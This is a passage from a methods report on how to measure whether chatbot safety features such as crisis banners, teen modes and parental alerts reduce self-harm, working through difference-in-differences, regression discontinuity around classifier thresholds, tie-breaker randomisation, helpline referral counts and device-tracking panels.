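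The evaluation also tracked whether people went on to contact the helpline, which few studies of AI products have done. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 490 recorded visits to the Stop It Now website. The helpline identified 68 calls and chats, from 46 people, that probably resulted from the project. Some callers wanted help to change, but others were angry and wanted the helpline to remove the warning. Requests for information through the chatbot declined over time, perhaps because the same people kept seeing it.

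With little extra effort, Aylo could have made the study much stronger by supplying figures for the same searches in a country without the chatbot or by showing the chatbot to a random half of browsers.

### Applying the design to ChatGPT

Common Sense Media ran the same prompts before and after ChatGPT for Teens launched. The web version of its assessment, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, calls the launch a natural experiment, but measuring harm to teenagers would require a different study.

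#### Dates

OpenAI released the teen version to teenagers' accounts gradually. Evaluators would need to know when each account got it and how OpenAI chose the order. If the order was effectively random, accounts that got it late are a good comparison for those that got it early. If the release took only a few weeks, evaluators could detect effects on helpline contacts, but probably not on suicide attempts.

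Some of the dates recorded for when accounts got a feature will be wrong or will depend on the user's behavior. OpenAI's system estimates age partly from what people talk about and when they are active, so a 15-year-old who registered as an adult may get the teen version only after weeks of chats about school. *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* (2025) shows that wrong dates can bias even the newer difference-in-differences methods. It is safer to group accounts by stated age and planned release date, whichever version they used, though this dilutes the measured effect.

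People can also react to news of a feature before they have it, for instance by confiding less in ChatGPT once they read about new alerts. The "before" period should therefore end before the announcement.

#### Outcomes and comparison groups

Outsiders could compare hospital visits for self-harm among people aged 16 and 17, who should get the teen version, with visits among those aged 18 and 19, who shouldn't. But the start of the school year, soon after the launch, may affect the two groups differently. Subtracting the difference between the same age groups in an earlier year can correct for this. That year should be 2024, because OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. The figures below are invented.

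| Self-harm visits per 100,000 | June and July | September and October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–17, 2024 | 100 | 125 | +25 |
| Aged 18–19, 2024 | 80 | 88 | +8 |
| Aged 16–17, 2026 | 100 | 118 | +18 |
| Aged 18–19, 2026 | 80 | 87 | +7 |

In 2026, visits rise by 11 more among the younger group, compared with 17 more in 2024, so the estimated effect of the teen version is 6 fewer visits per 100,000. The 2026 figures alone would suggest harm. The estimate assumes that the gap between the two age groups would otherwise have widened equally in both years. Evaluators should repeat the calculation for pairs of years before any of these features existed, when the result should be close to zero. They could also do the same for visits that ChatGPT can't plausibly affect, such as those for appendicitis.

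Hospital figures include teenagers who don't use ChatGPT. In a survey by the Youth AI Safety Institute, 40% of 9- to 17-year-olds said they had used it. If the share is similar among older teenagers and users are at average risk, a 10% fall in visits among users would reduce total visits by 4%.

The estimate would also combine the effects of everything in the launch. Along with safety features, OpenAI added reminders that steer teenagers from homework shortcuts to a tutoring mode, which could affect their mental health by raising or lowering their stress over homework. Evaluators could separate the effects of the alerts, the break reminders and the study tools if OpenAI released them on different dates.

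Trusted Contact suits this design less well because few people are likely to enrol. If 2% of a state's adults have named a contact, and the feature prevents a quarter of suicides among them, the state's suicides fall by 0.5%. In a state with 1,000 suicides a year, chance alone typically moves the number by about 3%. Randomised invitations would be better. Staggered release dates would be useful mainly for outcomes such as whether people have talked to someone about how they feel.

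#### Friends

A teenager whose parents receive an alert may get help and then persuade a friend to get help too. If the friend is in the comparison group, the study will underestimate the benefit. Suppose alerts prevent 10 harms among teenagers who have them and another 4 among their friends in an equally large comparison group. The difference between the groups is then 6, although the alerts prevented 14. The study can also overestimate the benefit if teenagers with the new restrictions borrow a friend's unrestricted account and come to harm there.

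Releasing a feature by area instead of by account reduces this problem, since most friends live near each other. For its next feature, OpenAI could randomly divide 200 metropolitan areas into five batches and release it to one batch a month. The first batch would have the feature for four months before the last one got it. The result would then include the effect on friends in the same area, as it did in the Facebook study. It would be less precise, though, because evaluators would be comparing 200 areas instead of millions of accounts.

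## Comparing users just above and just below a classifier threshold

Even when a company releases a crisis redirect to everyone on the same day, some users in distress don't see it because their classifier scores fall just below the threshold. Regression discontinuity compares these users with those who score just above it. The two groups should otherwise be alike. The company doesn't have to withhold the feature from anyone or delay a launch, and its logs may already contain most of the data.

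### Why near misses make a good comparison

The design needs a score and a threshold at or above which cases get the feature. Suppose a chatbot's classifier scores each message from 0 to 1, and a banner appears when the score is 0.80 or higher. People whose messages score 0.95 are probably in much more danger than people whose messages score 0.30, so comparing everyone above the threshold with everyone below it would bring back the selection problem. But a message that scores 0.801 may differ from one that scores 0.799 by a single word. The people who wrote them should be about equally likely to have attempted suicide before, or to have a friend nearby, even if the company knows nothing about either.

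*Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2025) describes a study by Goulden and colleagues of whether the contrast dye used in some CT scans damages the kidneys. The study covered 156,028 emergency patients. Guidelines recommended the scan when a blood test result was above a certain level. Patients above that level were about 60 years old on average and those below it about 50, so age could have explained a difference in kidney function between the two groups. Near the threshold, the age gap was much smaller, and the patients were similar in the other ways the researchers measured.

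The key assumption is that, without the feature, average outcomes would change smoothly as the score rises past the threshold. If they jump there instead, the feature is the likely cause.

### Fitting a line on each side

The usual estimate takes four steps, which Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019), in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, set out in detail.

1. Choose a bandwidth, the distance from the threshold within which cases count. With a bandwidth of 0.05, the analysis includes scores from 0.75 to 0.85.
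2. Give each case a weight of 1 − (distance from the threshold ÷ bandwidth). A message at 0.80 gets a weight of 1, and one at 0.825 gets a weight of one half.
3. Fit a straight line to the cases below the threshold and another to the cases above it, each of the form: outcome = a + b × (score − threshold).
4. Subtract one line's value at the threshold from the other's.

When everyone above the threshold gets the feature and nobody below it does, researchers call the design sharp, and the result of the last step is the effect:

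effect at the threshold = a (above) − a (below)

The lines matter because risk rises with the score even within a narrow band. Suppose the share of users who write another crisis message within a week rises by 0.2 percentage points for every 0.01 increase in the score. At the threshold, the line for scores below it reaches 12.0% and the line for scores above it starts at 10.5%, a drop of 1.5 points. If scores are evenly spread, the averages would be 11.5% for users scoring 0.75 to 0.80 and 11.0% for those scoring 0.80 to 0.85, a difference of only 0.5 points.

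A wider bandwidth includes more users, which reduces the influence of chance, but a straight line may fit the wider range of scores badly. Standard software picks the width that best balances these two sources of error. That width shrinks slowly as the number of users grows, halving when there are 32 times as many. Cattaneo and colleagues recommend this automatic choice partly because it stops evaluators from trying different widths until they get a result they like.

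A hospital study shows that the choice of bandwidth can change the conclusion. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, evaluated a model that recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. When the score reaches 65 out of 100, the patient's nurse and doctor receive an alert and instructions to meet and discuss the case. Of 9,938 patients, 963 had a highest score within 7 points of the threshold. The alert appeared to reduce emergencies, such as transfers to intensive care, by 10.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 20.1. The researchers found no significant jump at 65 among patients on wards without the alerts, which supports the result. But the result is still fragile, because the interval included zero with bandwidths above 9 points.

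### When the threshold doesn't fully decide who gets the feature

For most features, the threshold only partly determines who sees them. Some users just below it may see a banner because a different classifier flagged them. Others just above it may not see one because the banner, like Claude's, doesn't reappear for about two hours. Researchers call this design fuzzy. The table continues the invented example.

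| | Just below the threshold | Just above it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the banner | 10% | 85% | +75 points |
| Wrote another crisis message within a week | 12.0% | 10.5% | −1.5 points |

The fuzzy estimator divides one jump by the other:

effect of the banner = jump in the outcome ÷ jump in the share who saw the banner = −1.5 ÷ 0.75 = −2 points

With 1,000 users on each side, crossing the threshold leads 750 more people to see the banner and 15 fewer to write another crisis message. If the banner explains the whole difference, it lowered the share of those 750 people who wrote another crisis message by 2 percentage points (15 out of 750).

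This is the same calculation as for randomised invitations, with the threshold in place of the invitation, so the same limits and assumptions apply. Dividing by a small jump also magnifies chance errors. In the CT study, crossing the threshold changed a standard measure of kidney function by −0.1 units (interval −1.2 to 1.1), while the estimated effect of the scan itself was −0.4 units (interval −4.9 to 4.0).

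### Hidden and deleted comments on Facebook

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), a study of Facebook comments, is the best example from a large online platform. Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement scores each comment from 0 to 1. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment unless a reader chooses to view all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment and warns the commenter.

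The researchers, one of whom worked at Meta, analysed 412 million public comments that 1.3 million American adults wrote between June and August 2022. For each user, they took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold. They then counted how many comments the user wrote over the next 7 to 28 days and, as a measure of rule-breaking, how many of those Facebook hid or deleted. They did the same for each thread (all the comments on one post). The design was fuzzy because Facebook can also delete a comment below the threshold after a user reports it, and other systems can exempt a comment above it.

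The table gives the estimated effects of deletion. Asterisks mark those that chance alone would be unlikely to produce.

| Group | Change in later comments | Change in comments hidden or deleted |
|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders, 7 days | −4.6* | −0.12* |
| First-time offenders, 28 days | −2.0 | −0.19* |
| Repeat offenders, 28 days | −9.8 | −0.28* |
| Threads with up to 20 earlier comments | −13.2* | −0.95* |
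| Threads with more than 20 earlier comments | +43.2 | +2.3 |

Deletion roughly halved rule-breaking in the following week among first-time offenders near the threshold. Those just below it wrote about 13 comments that week, and Facebook hid or deleted 0.23 of them on average. In short threads, rule-breaking also fell among people other than the deleted comment's author.

Part of the first week's improvement may come from people writing less. Comments fell by about 35% among first-time offenders, which would by itself lower the number of rule-breaking comments by about 0.08, or two-thirds of the estimated effect. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that people gradually went back to commenting as much as before but kept breaking fewer rules. The lasting fall in rule-breaking is well supported, but the return to normal commenting is less certain because the 28-day estimate is compatible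 with anything from 10 fewer comments to 6 more.

Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on any group. The one-week analysis of first-time offenders included 723,278 people, enough to rule out an effect close to the size of deletion's. Its confidence interval ran from 0.011 fewer rule-breaking comments to 0.026 more. People whose comments were hidden may not have known that anything had happened, whereas deletion came with a warning.

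The usual checks supported the design. Comments did not bunch on one side of either threshold. The researchers also repeated the whole analysis on behaviour before the comment, which neither hiding nor deletion could have affected, and found no significant jumps. Small changes in bandwidth made little difference to the results.

The results apply only to comments near the two thresholds, so hiding might work better on more extreme ones. Facebook was already hiding comments just below the deletion threshold, so the study compares deletion with hiding, not with leaving comments visible. If hiding has some benefit, the full effect of deletion is larger than the estimate. Facebook's policy is meant to prevent offline violence, which the study did not measure.

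### The US veterans' programme REACH VET

REACH VET, the veterans' programme mentioned earlier, also uses a threshold. Each month, its algorithm flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk of suicide at each of 141 facilities. Clinicians then review the flagged patients' treatment and try to contact them.

*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) used patients ranked between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3% as its comparison group. They were also at high risk, but the programme didn't flag them. Comparing them directly with patients in the top 0.1% would be unfair, since the top group is at higher risk. Following only the top group over time would be affected by regression to the mean, because a recent suicide attempt raises a patient's score.

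To correct for both problems, the researchers also ran the algorithm on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, to find the patients it would have flagged. They then calculated a triple difference:

effect = (change in top tier − change in next tier, with the programme) − (change in top tier − change in next tier, before the programme)

The table shows how the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt changed between the six months before they entered a tier and the six months after.

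| Period | Top 0.1% | Next tier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018, with the programme | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |
| 2014–2015, before the programme | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| Triple difference | | | −2 points |

A before-and-after report on the flagged patients would have made it look as if the programme reduced attempts by 10 points, but attempts fell by 7 points among similar patients when there was no programme.

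McCarthy and colleagues estimated a reduction of 2 points, which grew to 5 after they adjusted for age and sex. An increase that large is surprising, because the average age and the share of men in each tier were nearly the same in both periods. The smaller estimate is probably safer. Trends in attempts also differed slightly before patients entered the tiers, and the triple difference didn't fully remove this. But clinicians who pay closer attention to a patient may record more attempts, which would hide some of the benefit.

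The programme was also still getting started. Staff reached about a third of flagged patients in the study's first month, compared with about 60% in the last. The result is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes the patients staff didn't reach.

The 2021 evaluation found no association with suicide deaths within six months. Dent and colleagues looked again in 2025, with more patients and up to two years of follow-up. Over 24 months, people in the top tier died by suicide at 1.58 times the rate of the next tier before the programme, and at 1.46 times the rate with it. Dividing 1.46 by 1.58 gives the hazard ratio of 0.92 mentioned earlier (95% interval 0.68 to 1.24). The ratios at 6 and 12 months were 1.18 and 1.25, which were also compatible with no effect. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

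#### Why this isn't a regression discontinuity

Both evaluations compare whole tiers of patients on either side of a threshold, so someone at the very top of the ranking counts the same as someone who barely entered the top 0.1%. Neither evaluation estimates a jump at the threshold. Before the programme began, one tier had a suicide rate 1.58 times as high as the other. The evaluations assume, as in difference-in-differences, that the gap between the tiers would have stayed the same without the programme.

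The next tier in the 2021 evaluation also excluded anyone who entered the top 0.1% during the following six months, so it left out many of the people whose risk was rising. A regression discontinuity has to include everyone near the threshold, whatever happens to them later.

A true regression discontinuity would compare patients ranked just inside and just outside the top 0.1% at their own facility. An average facility has about 44,500 patients and flags about 45 a month. Taking the five nearest patients on each side at every facility would give about 1,400 people a month. At the suicide rates in these tiers, only about three would die by suicide within six months. Evaluators could combine several years of data, but many of the same patients would appear month after month.

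### What can go wrong in a chatbot

Chatbot data have an advantage over the veterans' data because far more people score close to the threshold. But several features of chatbots can invalidate the design.

#### Many scores per user

A user who writes 50 messages has 50 scores, and evaluators have to choose one. The highest score shows whether the user ever reached the threshold, but if the user wrote that message after seeing a banner, the banner may have affected its score.

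Suppose an analysis groups people by their highest score, and two people write messages that score 0.81 and 0.79, just above and just below the threshold for showing a banner. Without a banner, both would go on to write a message that scores 0.95. The first person sees the banner, calms down, and scores 0.60 the next time. Their highest score is still 0.81, so they stay in the comparison. The second person sees no banner and reaches 0.95, which is too far from the threshold to be included. The comparison therefore keeps people who were getting worse if they were just above the threshold but drops them if they were just below it, which makes the banner look less helpful than it is.

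*Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) calculates the size of this error for a model with two scores per patient. In one example, an alert that lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 4 percentage points appears to raise it by 1. Neither narrowing the bandwidth nor adjusting for other patient data helps.

Gallo and colleagues used each patient's highest score in the hospital study. They expected any bias from this to make the alert look less effective, but Hait shows that the error can go in either direction. If alerts raise later scores, for instance because nurses then take more measurements, a true reduction of 4 points can look like 4.4. Hait did not reanalyse the hospital's data, so nobody knows how much this affected the result.

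Evaluators can fix this by using a score from before the feature could have had any effect. In Hait's simulations, a fuzzy design based on each patient's first score gave an average estimate of −3.9 points, very close to the true effect of −4. This design assumes that an early alert works as well as a later one. Most chatbot users' first messages score far from the threshold, so evaluators could instead use each user's first message that scores within a narrow band around it, as the Facebook researchers did. They should exclude anyone who had seen the banner before that message.

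#### Several classifiers

A chatbot might have one classifier for suicidal thoughts and another for eating disorders, and show the same banner if either score is high enough. Someone just below the first threshold could then see the banner because of the second. Evaluators can limit the comparison to users whose other scores were clearly too low to trigger the banner, so that only one threshold determines who sees it. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs: Extensions* (Cattaneo and colleagues, 2023) covers rules that require two or more scores to be high enough.

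One threshold can also trigger several features. If the chatbot starts to reply more cautiously at 0.80 as well, the jump in outcomes combines the effects of the banner and the new replies. The company could separate them by showing the banner at 0.80 and changing the replies at 0.84, much as Facebook has different thresholds for hiding and deleting.

Some classifiers produce only a few distinct scores. *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) gives the example of a simple decision tree with three end points, and so only three possible scores. If a chatbot's classifier rates messages as low, medium or high risk, there are no near misses, because everyone rated medium differs from everyone rated high by a whole category. Questionnaires have the same problem. *Can routine assessment of older people's mental health lead to improved outcomes* describes a programme that contacted a person's doctor if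 they scored 10 or more on a 15-point depression scale. The closest comparison is with people who scored 9, who reported one symptom fewer. A chatbot company can often avoid this problem by logging the more detailed score behind each category.

#### Human review

When human reviewers must approve each alert, evaluators should compare everyone just above the threshold with everyone just below it. Comparing only the approved cases with those below would bias the result, because reviewers have already picked out the most worrying ones. Since only some people above the threshold have an alert approved, evaluators should treat the design as a fuzzy regression discontinuity.

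Even then, the fuzzy formula can give the wrong answer for a feature like Trusted Contact. Suppose crossing the threshold lowers the rate of later harm by 1 percentage point, and reviewers send a notice in 20% of cases. Dividing 1 by 0.2 gives an estimated reduction of 5 points from the notices. But before the reviewers decide, ChatGPT tells users that it may notify their contact. If that message led people to seek help themselves, the notices may have had no effect. The 1-point effect of crossing the threshold is still correct, and evaluators should report it as the main result.

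#### Changing thresholds

Companies adjust their thresholds and retrain their classifiers. If the threshold moves from 0.80 to 0.70 in March, a message that scores 0.75 triggers the banner in April but not in February. A new version of the classifier might also give the same message a different score. Analysts who ignored these changes would see a less distinct jump at the threshold or miss it.

The company should therefore log the classifier version and the current threshold with every score. Evaluators can then measure each score's distance from the threshold at that time, analyse each version separately and average the results. As a simple check, they can plot the share of users who saw the banner at each score, which should jump only at the recorded threshold. They can also check old thresholds. Once the banner no longer starts at 0.80, outcomes shouldn't jump there, and if they do, something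 else must be causing the jump.

#### Users who rephrase

The review *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2021) describes people's ability to precisely control their own scores as the most important threat to any such design. If teenagers who want to avoid an alert know how to word a message so that it scores 0.79, the group just below the threshold will contain more people who are hiding something.

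Chatbot users don't see their scores, so few could deliberately stay below the threshold on the first try. After seeing a banner or two, though, some may learn which words trigger it. The standard check is to count the messages on each side of the threshold, because a pile-up just below it suggests that people are avoiding the banner. Evaluators should also check that users on each side are similar in ways the banner can't have affected, such as account age, and repeat the analysis without the cases closest to the threshold.

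The count can miss real problems. Hait shows that if an alert raises some people's later scores and lowers others', the changes can cancel out in the count but still distort the result. Using each person's score from before they first saw the feature protects against both problems.

#### The most severe cases

A regression discontinuity estimates the effect at the threshold. In the invented example, the banner lowers renewed crisis messages by 2 points among people who score about 0.80. It could help people who score 0.98 much more, or do nothing for them because they need a person to intervene. A company deciding whether to lower its threshold slightly needs the effect at 0.80, but that effect is a poor guide to whether the banner protects the people in the greatest danger.

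Many people who come to harm may also be far below the threshold. In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) calculated the programme's risk scores for five months of 2018. On average, 179 patients a month died by suicide, and only 3 or 4 of them were among the roughly 6,300 patients above the threshold (the top 0.1% of scores). Even if the programme had saved every flagged patient, it would have prevented only about 2% of the deaths.

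A company that sets different thresholds in different countries could estimate the safety feature's effect at each threshold and see whether the effect grows or shrinks as risk rises. This works only if the countries are otherwise similar.

### Randomly shifting the threshold

A company can measure the banner's effect over a wider range of scores by randomizing who sees it near the threshold. In a tie-breaker design, it replaces the single threshold of 0.80 with two, at 0.75 and 0.85. Everyone above 0.85 sees the banner, nobody below 0.75 does, and each user in between has a random 50% chance of seeing it.

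Randomizing only between 0.75 and 0.85 is easier to defend than an ordinary holdout because the people with the highest scores always see the banner. Half of those between 0.80 and 0.85 lose it, but half of those between 0.75 and 0.80 gain it. A classifier is also too imprecise to show that someone at 0.82 needs help more than someone at 0.78. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) traces this argument to the 1970s, when Boruch considered randomizing only where differences in score are essentially arbitrary.

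The coin toss also makes the study more precise. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, give a formula for the case where scores are evenly spread and outcomes follow a straight line on each side:

precision relative to regression discontinuity = 1 + 3Δ² × (2 − Δ²)

Here Δ is the share of people in the study for whom the coin toss decides whether they get the safety feature. The next table applies the formula to the earlier example of a 10% fall in suicide attempts from a rate of 5%. Detecting that fall takes about 56,000 people in a full experiment.

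| Share decided by coin toss | Relative precision | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (regression discontinuity) | 1 | 224,000 |
| 20% | 1.24 | 181,000 |
| 50% | 2.31 | 97,000 |
| Everyone (full experiment) | 4 | 56,000 |

If scores follow a bell curve instead, a full experiment is 2.75 times as precise as a regression discontinuity. In both cases, everyone in the required sample must have a score within the range under study, and a fuzzy design requires even more people.

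The company could also draw each user's threshold at random between 0.75 and 0.85. A message that scores 0.82 would then trigger the banner for 70% of users, and one that scores 0.77 for 20%. Owen and Varian find that a sliding scale like this has little statistical advantage over a coin toss, but some people may find it fairer, because users whose messages score higher are more likely to see the banner.

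Each user should keep the same threshold throughout, for the same reason that an experiment should randomise users instead of messages. Shifting the threshold for all users together, for instance once a day, is a weaker design because people with similar scores would nearly always get the same treatment. According to *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020), this should typically make the estimate much less precise.

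Personal thresholds also solve the problem of repeated scores. The company draws them before anyone writes a message, so evaluators can compare people with low thresholds to people with high ones, starting from each person's first message between 0.75 and 0.85. It no longer matters if the banner changes what people write afterwards, because the evaluators don't use later scores to form the groups.

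The random band could extend to the top of the scale, which would let the company measure the banner's effect on the most severe cases. But some of the people in the greatest danger would then see no banner, and the company would face the same objection as with any other holdout.

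## Studies outsiders can run without company data

Outside researchers, who can't change a company's thresholds or read its logs, can still use public records, ask helpline staff what they see, recruit volunteers who share their data, or build their own test chatbot. The table ranks these designs by how much each could reveal about whether a protection feature reduces harm.

| Rank | Design | A question it could settle | A question it couldn't |
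|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laws and launch dates | Do more people contact helplines once a state requires crisis redirects? | Do fewer people die by suicide? |
| 2 | Recruited panels | Do teenagers who take a break from one chatbot open another? | Do parental alerts prevent suicide attempts? |
| 3 | Laboratory trials | Which reply makes volunteers feel least dismissed? | Would someone in a crisis react the same way? |
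| 4 | Helpline records | How many callers say a chatbot sent them? | Would they have called anyway? |

Studies of laws rank first because they can compare real users with and without a safety feature, including some users who are in danger. Laboratory trials make a fairer comparison because researchers assign people at random, but the trials rarely include anyone in crisis.

### Laws and launch dates

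Nearly a dozen US states have recently passed laws requiring companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, according to Hanson. If the laws take effect on different dates, researchers can use difference-in-differences to compare changes in helpline contacts or emergency visits between states with and without a law.

Researchers who use a state law to study a safety feature first have to check whether the law changed the product. A company that must add a redirect in one state may well add it everywhere, because a single version is easier to maintain. The other states can then no longer serve as a comparison group. To find out whether and where the product changed, researchers could send the same scripted messages from accounts in several states before and after the law takes effect.

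Even if a safety feature changed in only one state, the effect on the whole population would be small. A state with 10 million people would have around 5 million chatbot users, since about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). If all 5 million are active every week and OpenAI's 0.15% estimate applies, 7,500 a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a redirect led an extra 2% of these people to contact a helpline, that would be 150 more people a week, or about 650 a month.

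The 988 line received 23.3 million contacts between July 2022 and March 2026, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). A state of this size would account for roughly 15,000 a month, so 650 more would be a rise of about 4%. But most large chatbots already recommended helplines before the laws passed. If 90% of the people at risk were using one of those, the law would add 65 contacts a month, or 0.4%. That is less than the 120 or so by which a monthly total of 15,000 typically varies by chance.

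An effect on emergency visits is even harder to detect. Suppose the state has 10,000 visits for self-harm a year, and a fifth of them are by people who take their distress to a chatbot. If a tenth of those people use a product that the law changes, and the new redirect prevents a tenth of their visits, the state will have 20 fewer visits. Eleven such states would have 220 fewer out of 110,000, which is still less than the typical chance variation of about 330.

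Helpline use can also change for reasons other than chatbot laws. Crisis Text Line's *Annual Trends* reports that the US service received more texts in 2025 than in any earlier year, and mentions wildfires and mass layoffs among that year's strains. If the layoffs were concentrated in states with new chatbot laws, the laws would appear to have sent more people to helplines. States also share responsibility for funding their 988 centres, and a legislature worried enough to regulate chatbots may increase that funding. Where a law protects only minors, adults in the same state can serve as a second comparison group.

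The public 988 figures also have gaps. 988 Lifeline's *988 In State Monthly Report* (2026) is based mainly on calls, but about a third of 988 contacts are texts and online chats, which people who have been typing to a chatbot may be especially likely to use. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, explains that 988 generally routes calls by the caller's approximate location, but texts and chats by area code or zip code. A student in California with a Texas phone number may therefore be counted in Texas when she texts. The government also plans to change how it routes texts, which could cause a sudden increase in a state's numbers without any change in who is asking for help.

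Chatbots may offer local helplines in some countries and not others, even when no law causes the difference. ThroughLine, the directory behind Claude's banner, lists more than 1,500 services. When it adds a service in a country that had none, chatbots that use the directory can start offering a local helpline there, even if the underlying model stays the same. Archived copies of the listings might show when each service was added, as old copies of Facebook's front page did for the college study. Researchers could then compare contacts with that helpline and with similar helplines that joined later. An effect would be easier to detect than in a study of state laws, because a few dozen extra contacts would be noticeable at a small helpline. But a helpline may join the directory just as it hires staff or starts to advertise, which would also increase contacts.

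### Asking helplines who sent their callers

Helpline records rank last on their own because they have no comparison group, but they could make a study of laws much more sensitive.

Several helplines report that chatbots are referring people to them. In South First's *Youngsters turn to AI for mental health* (2026), a psychologist at India's TeleMANAS line says some callers spend hours talking to ChatGPT before it suggests they call. eWeek's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse* reports a similar account from a British charity for people abused in childhood. Neither article includes a count of these callers. Total calls can't replace that count, because they also depend on everything else that leads people to call. The TeleMANAS centre where the psychologist works handled 71,427 calls in 2024 and 60,306 in 2025, a fall of 16%, even though some people called on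 ChatGPT's advice.

Crisis Text Line, ThroughLine and 988 do not appear to have published any count of referrals from AI products. Crisis Text Line has begun to look into it. *Natural Language Processing Analysis of Discussions about Chatbots In Crisis Conversations*, a conference poster by Olson, Madeira and Zuromski (2026), examined comments about chatbots in more than 12,000 crisis conversations from 2025. The published abstract doesn't report how many people made contact because a chatbot told them to.

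The closest thing to a public count comes from Childline, the British children's helpline. The House, a magazine about the UK Parliament, reports that AI or chatbots came up in 367 Childline counselling sessions between April and September 2025, more than four times as many as in the same months of 2024. The figure counts mentions rather than referrals, and some of those mentions were about children using AI to rate their looks or plan long fasts. It also depends on whether the child brings up AI and whether the counsellor records it.

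A helpline could get a better figure by asking a standard question near the end of a contact, once the person is calmer:

- What led you to contact us today? (The choices might include a friend, a school, a search engine, an advertisement or an AI chatbot.)
- If it was a chatbot, which one?
- Did it show you our number or link, or did you look us up afterwards?

Asking everyone how they found the helpline may be too much for short-staffed centres. In a survey cited by Pew Charitable Trusts, 71% of the 988 Lifeline centres that responded reported staffing problems. A random sample would be enough for an annual estimate. If a helpline with 100,000 contacts a year asked one person in ten and 2% named a chatbot, the 95% confidence interval for the year's chatbot referrals would be about 1,700 to 2,300. The sample would often miss the people in greatest danger, since a counsellor who is trying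 to keep someone alive shouldn't stop to ask the question.

Child Helpline International (2026) already advises its members to record whether an AI gave harmful instructions or behaved harmfully, and to keep such records only as necessary. The same form could easily include a question about referrals.

If each product gave out its own helpline number or link, as suggested earlier, counsellors wouldn't have to ask which product had referred someone. Text services could use a different keyword for each product instead. Saltz and Leibowicz quote a chatbot telling a user to text the word "HOME" to Crisis Text Line, and a word unique to that chatbot would identify it as the source. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes one-click messages to local helplines supplied through ThroughLine. Those messages could include the keyword automatically. Because ThroughLine serves competing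 companies, it could also publish a combined total without disclosing any one company's figures. These counts would still leave out people who remember the ordinary number and dial it later.

The next table again covers the state where a new law adds 65 contacts a month. Before the law, an assumed 300 people a month named a chatbot as their reason for calling.

| Contacts per month | Before the law | After the law | Change |
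|---|---|---|---|
| All contacts | 15,000 | 15,065 | +0.4% |
| Contacts who say a chatbot sent them | 300 | 365 | +22% |

A count of 300 typically varies by about 17 by chance, so a rise of 65 stands out, though it would be too small to detect in the total. The helplines would have to ask the same question in every state, starting well before the law takes effect.

Unlike the total, the narrower count can rise even when no more people call, because people who would have called anyway may now hear about the helpline from a chatbot first. If 35 such people call in a month along with 65 new callers, the count rises by 100. Researchers should therefore treat the rise as the most contacts the law could have added.

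The condition of the people chatbots refer to helplines matters as well as their number. *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people* (Casey, 2026) covers an Irish messaging service that says young people referred by chatbots arrive in greater distress, take longer to calm down and sometimes need the emergency services. Chatbots may be referring the people who most need a helpline, or these young people may have got worse during hours with a chatbot and would have been in less danger had they contacted the helpline at the start. The helpline can't tell which, because it sees them only after their chatbot conversations.

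### Panels that share device records and chats

A panel is a group of people who agree to let researchers follow them over time. The largest published panel study of young people and AI is *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026), which covered 6,488 people aged 4 to 17 between September 2024 and April 2025. It used records from Aura, an app that parents install to monitor their children's devices. The app logged when children typed into AI apps, and for ChatGPT it also used network data. Several of the researchers work for the company that sells Aura.

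About a third of them (2,072) used an AI app, including half of those aged 15 to 17. The median user spent 0.18 minutes (11 seconds) a day on it, while the mean was 2.37 minutes and the heaviest user averaged almost three hours.

Maheux and colleagues don't report how many heavy users there were, but their averages put an upper limit on the number. The 2,072 users averaged 2.37 minutes a day on AI apps, or about 4,900 minutes in total. If people who averaged 40 minutes or more accounted for all of that time, there could be at most 122 of them, or 1.9% of the panel. The real number must be lower, since the other users accounted for some of the time. People in a panel like this would hardly ever see a break reminder that appears after 90 minutes.

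People at risk of suicide would be even rarer. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, this panel would include about three in a given week. The study in the earlier example had 4,000 at-risk people and could detect a rise in helpline contacts from 10% to 13%. To find that many at-risk people in a year, the panel would need more than 51,000 AI users, or about 160,000 children including those who don't use AI, even if nobody was at risk in more than one week.

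Device records cover many apps, so unlike a single company's logs, they can show whether a teenager who closes ChatGPT after a reminder opens Character.AI a minute later. Seven of the 17 most-used AI apps in the study were companion apps, and together they accounted for at most a fifth of the AI users. The records don't include anything typed into a web browser or spoken aloud, and they may not count time spent reading. A teenager who appears to have stopped using AI may have moved to a laptop. The families in the study also chose to buy a monitoring app, so they are probably more likely than other families to turn on parental alerts.

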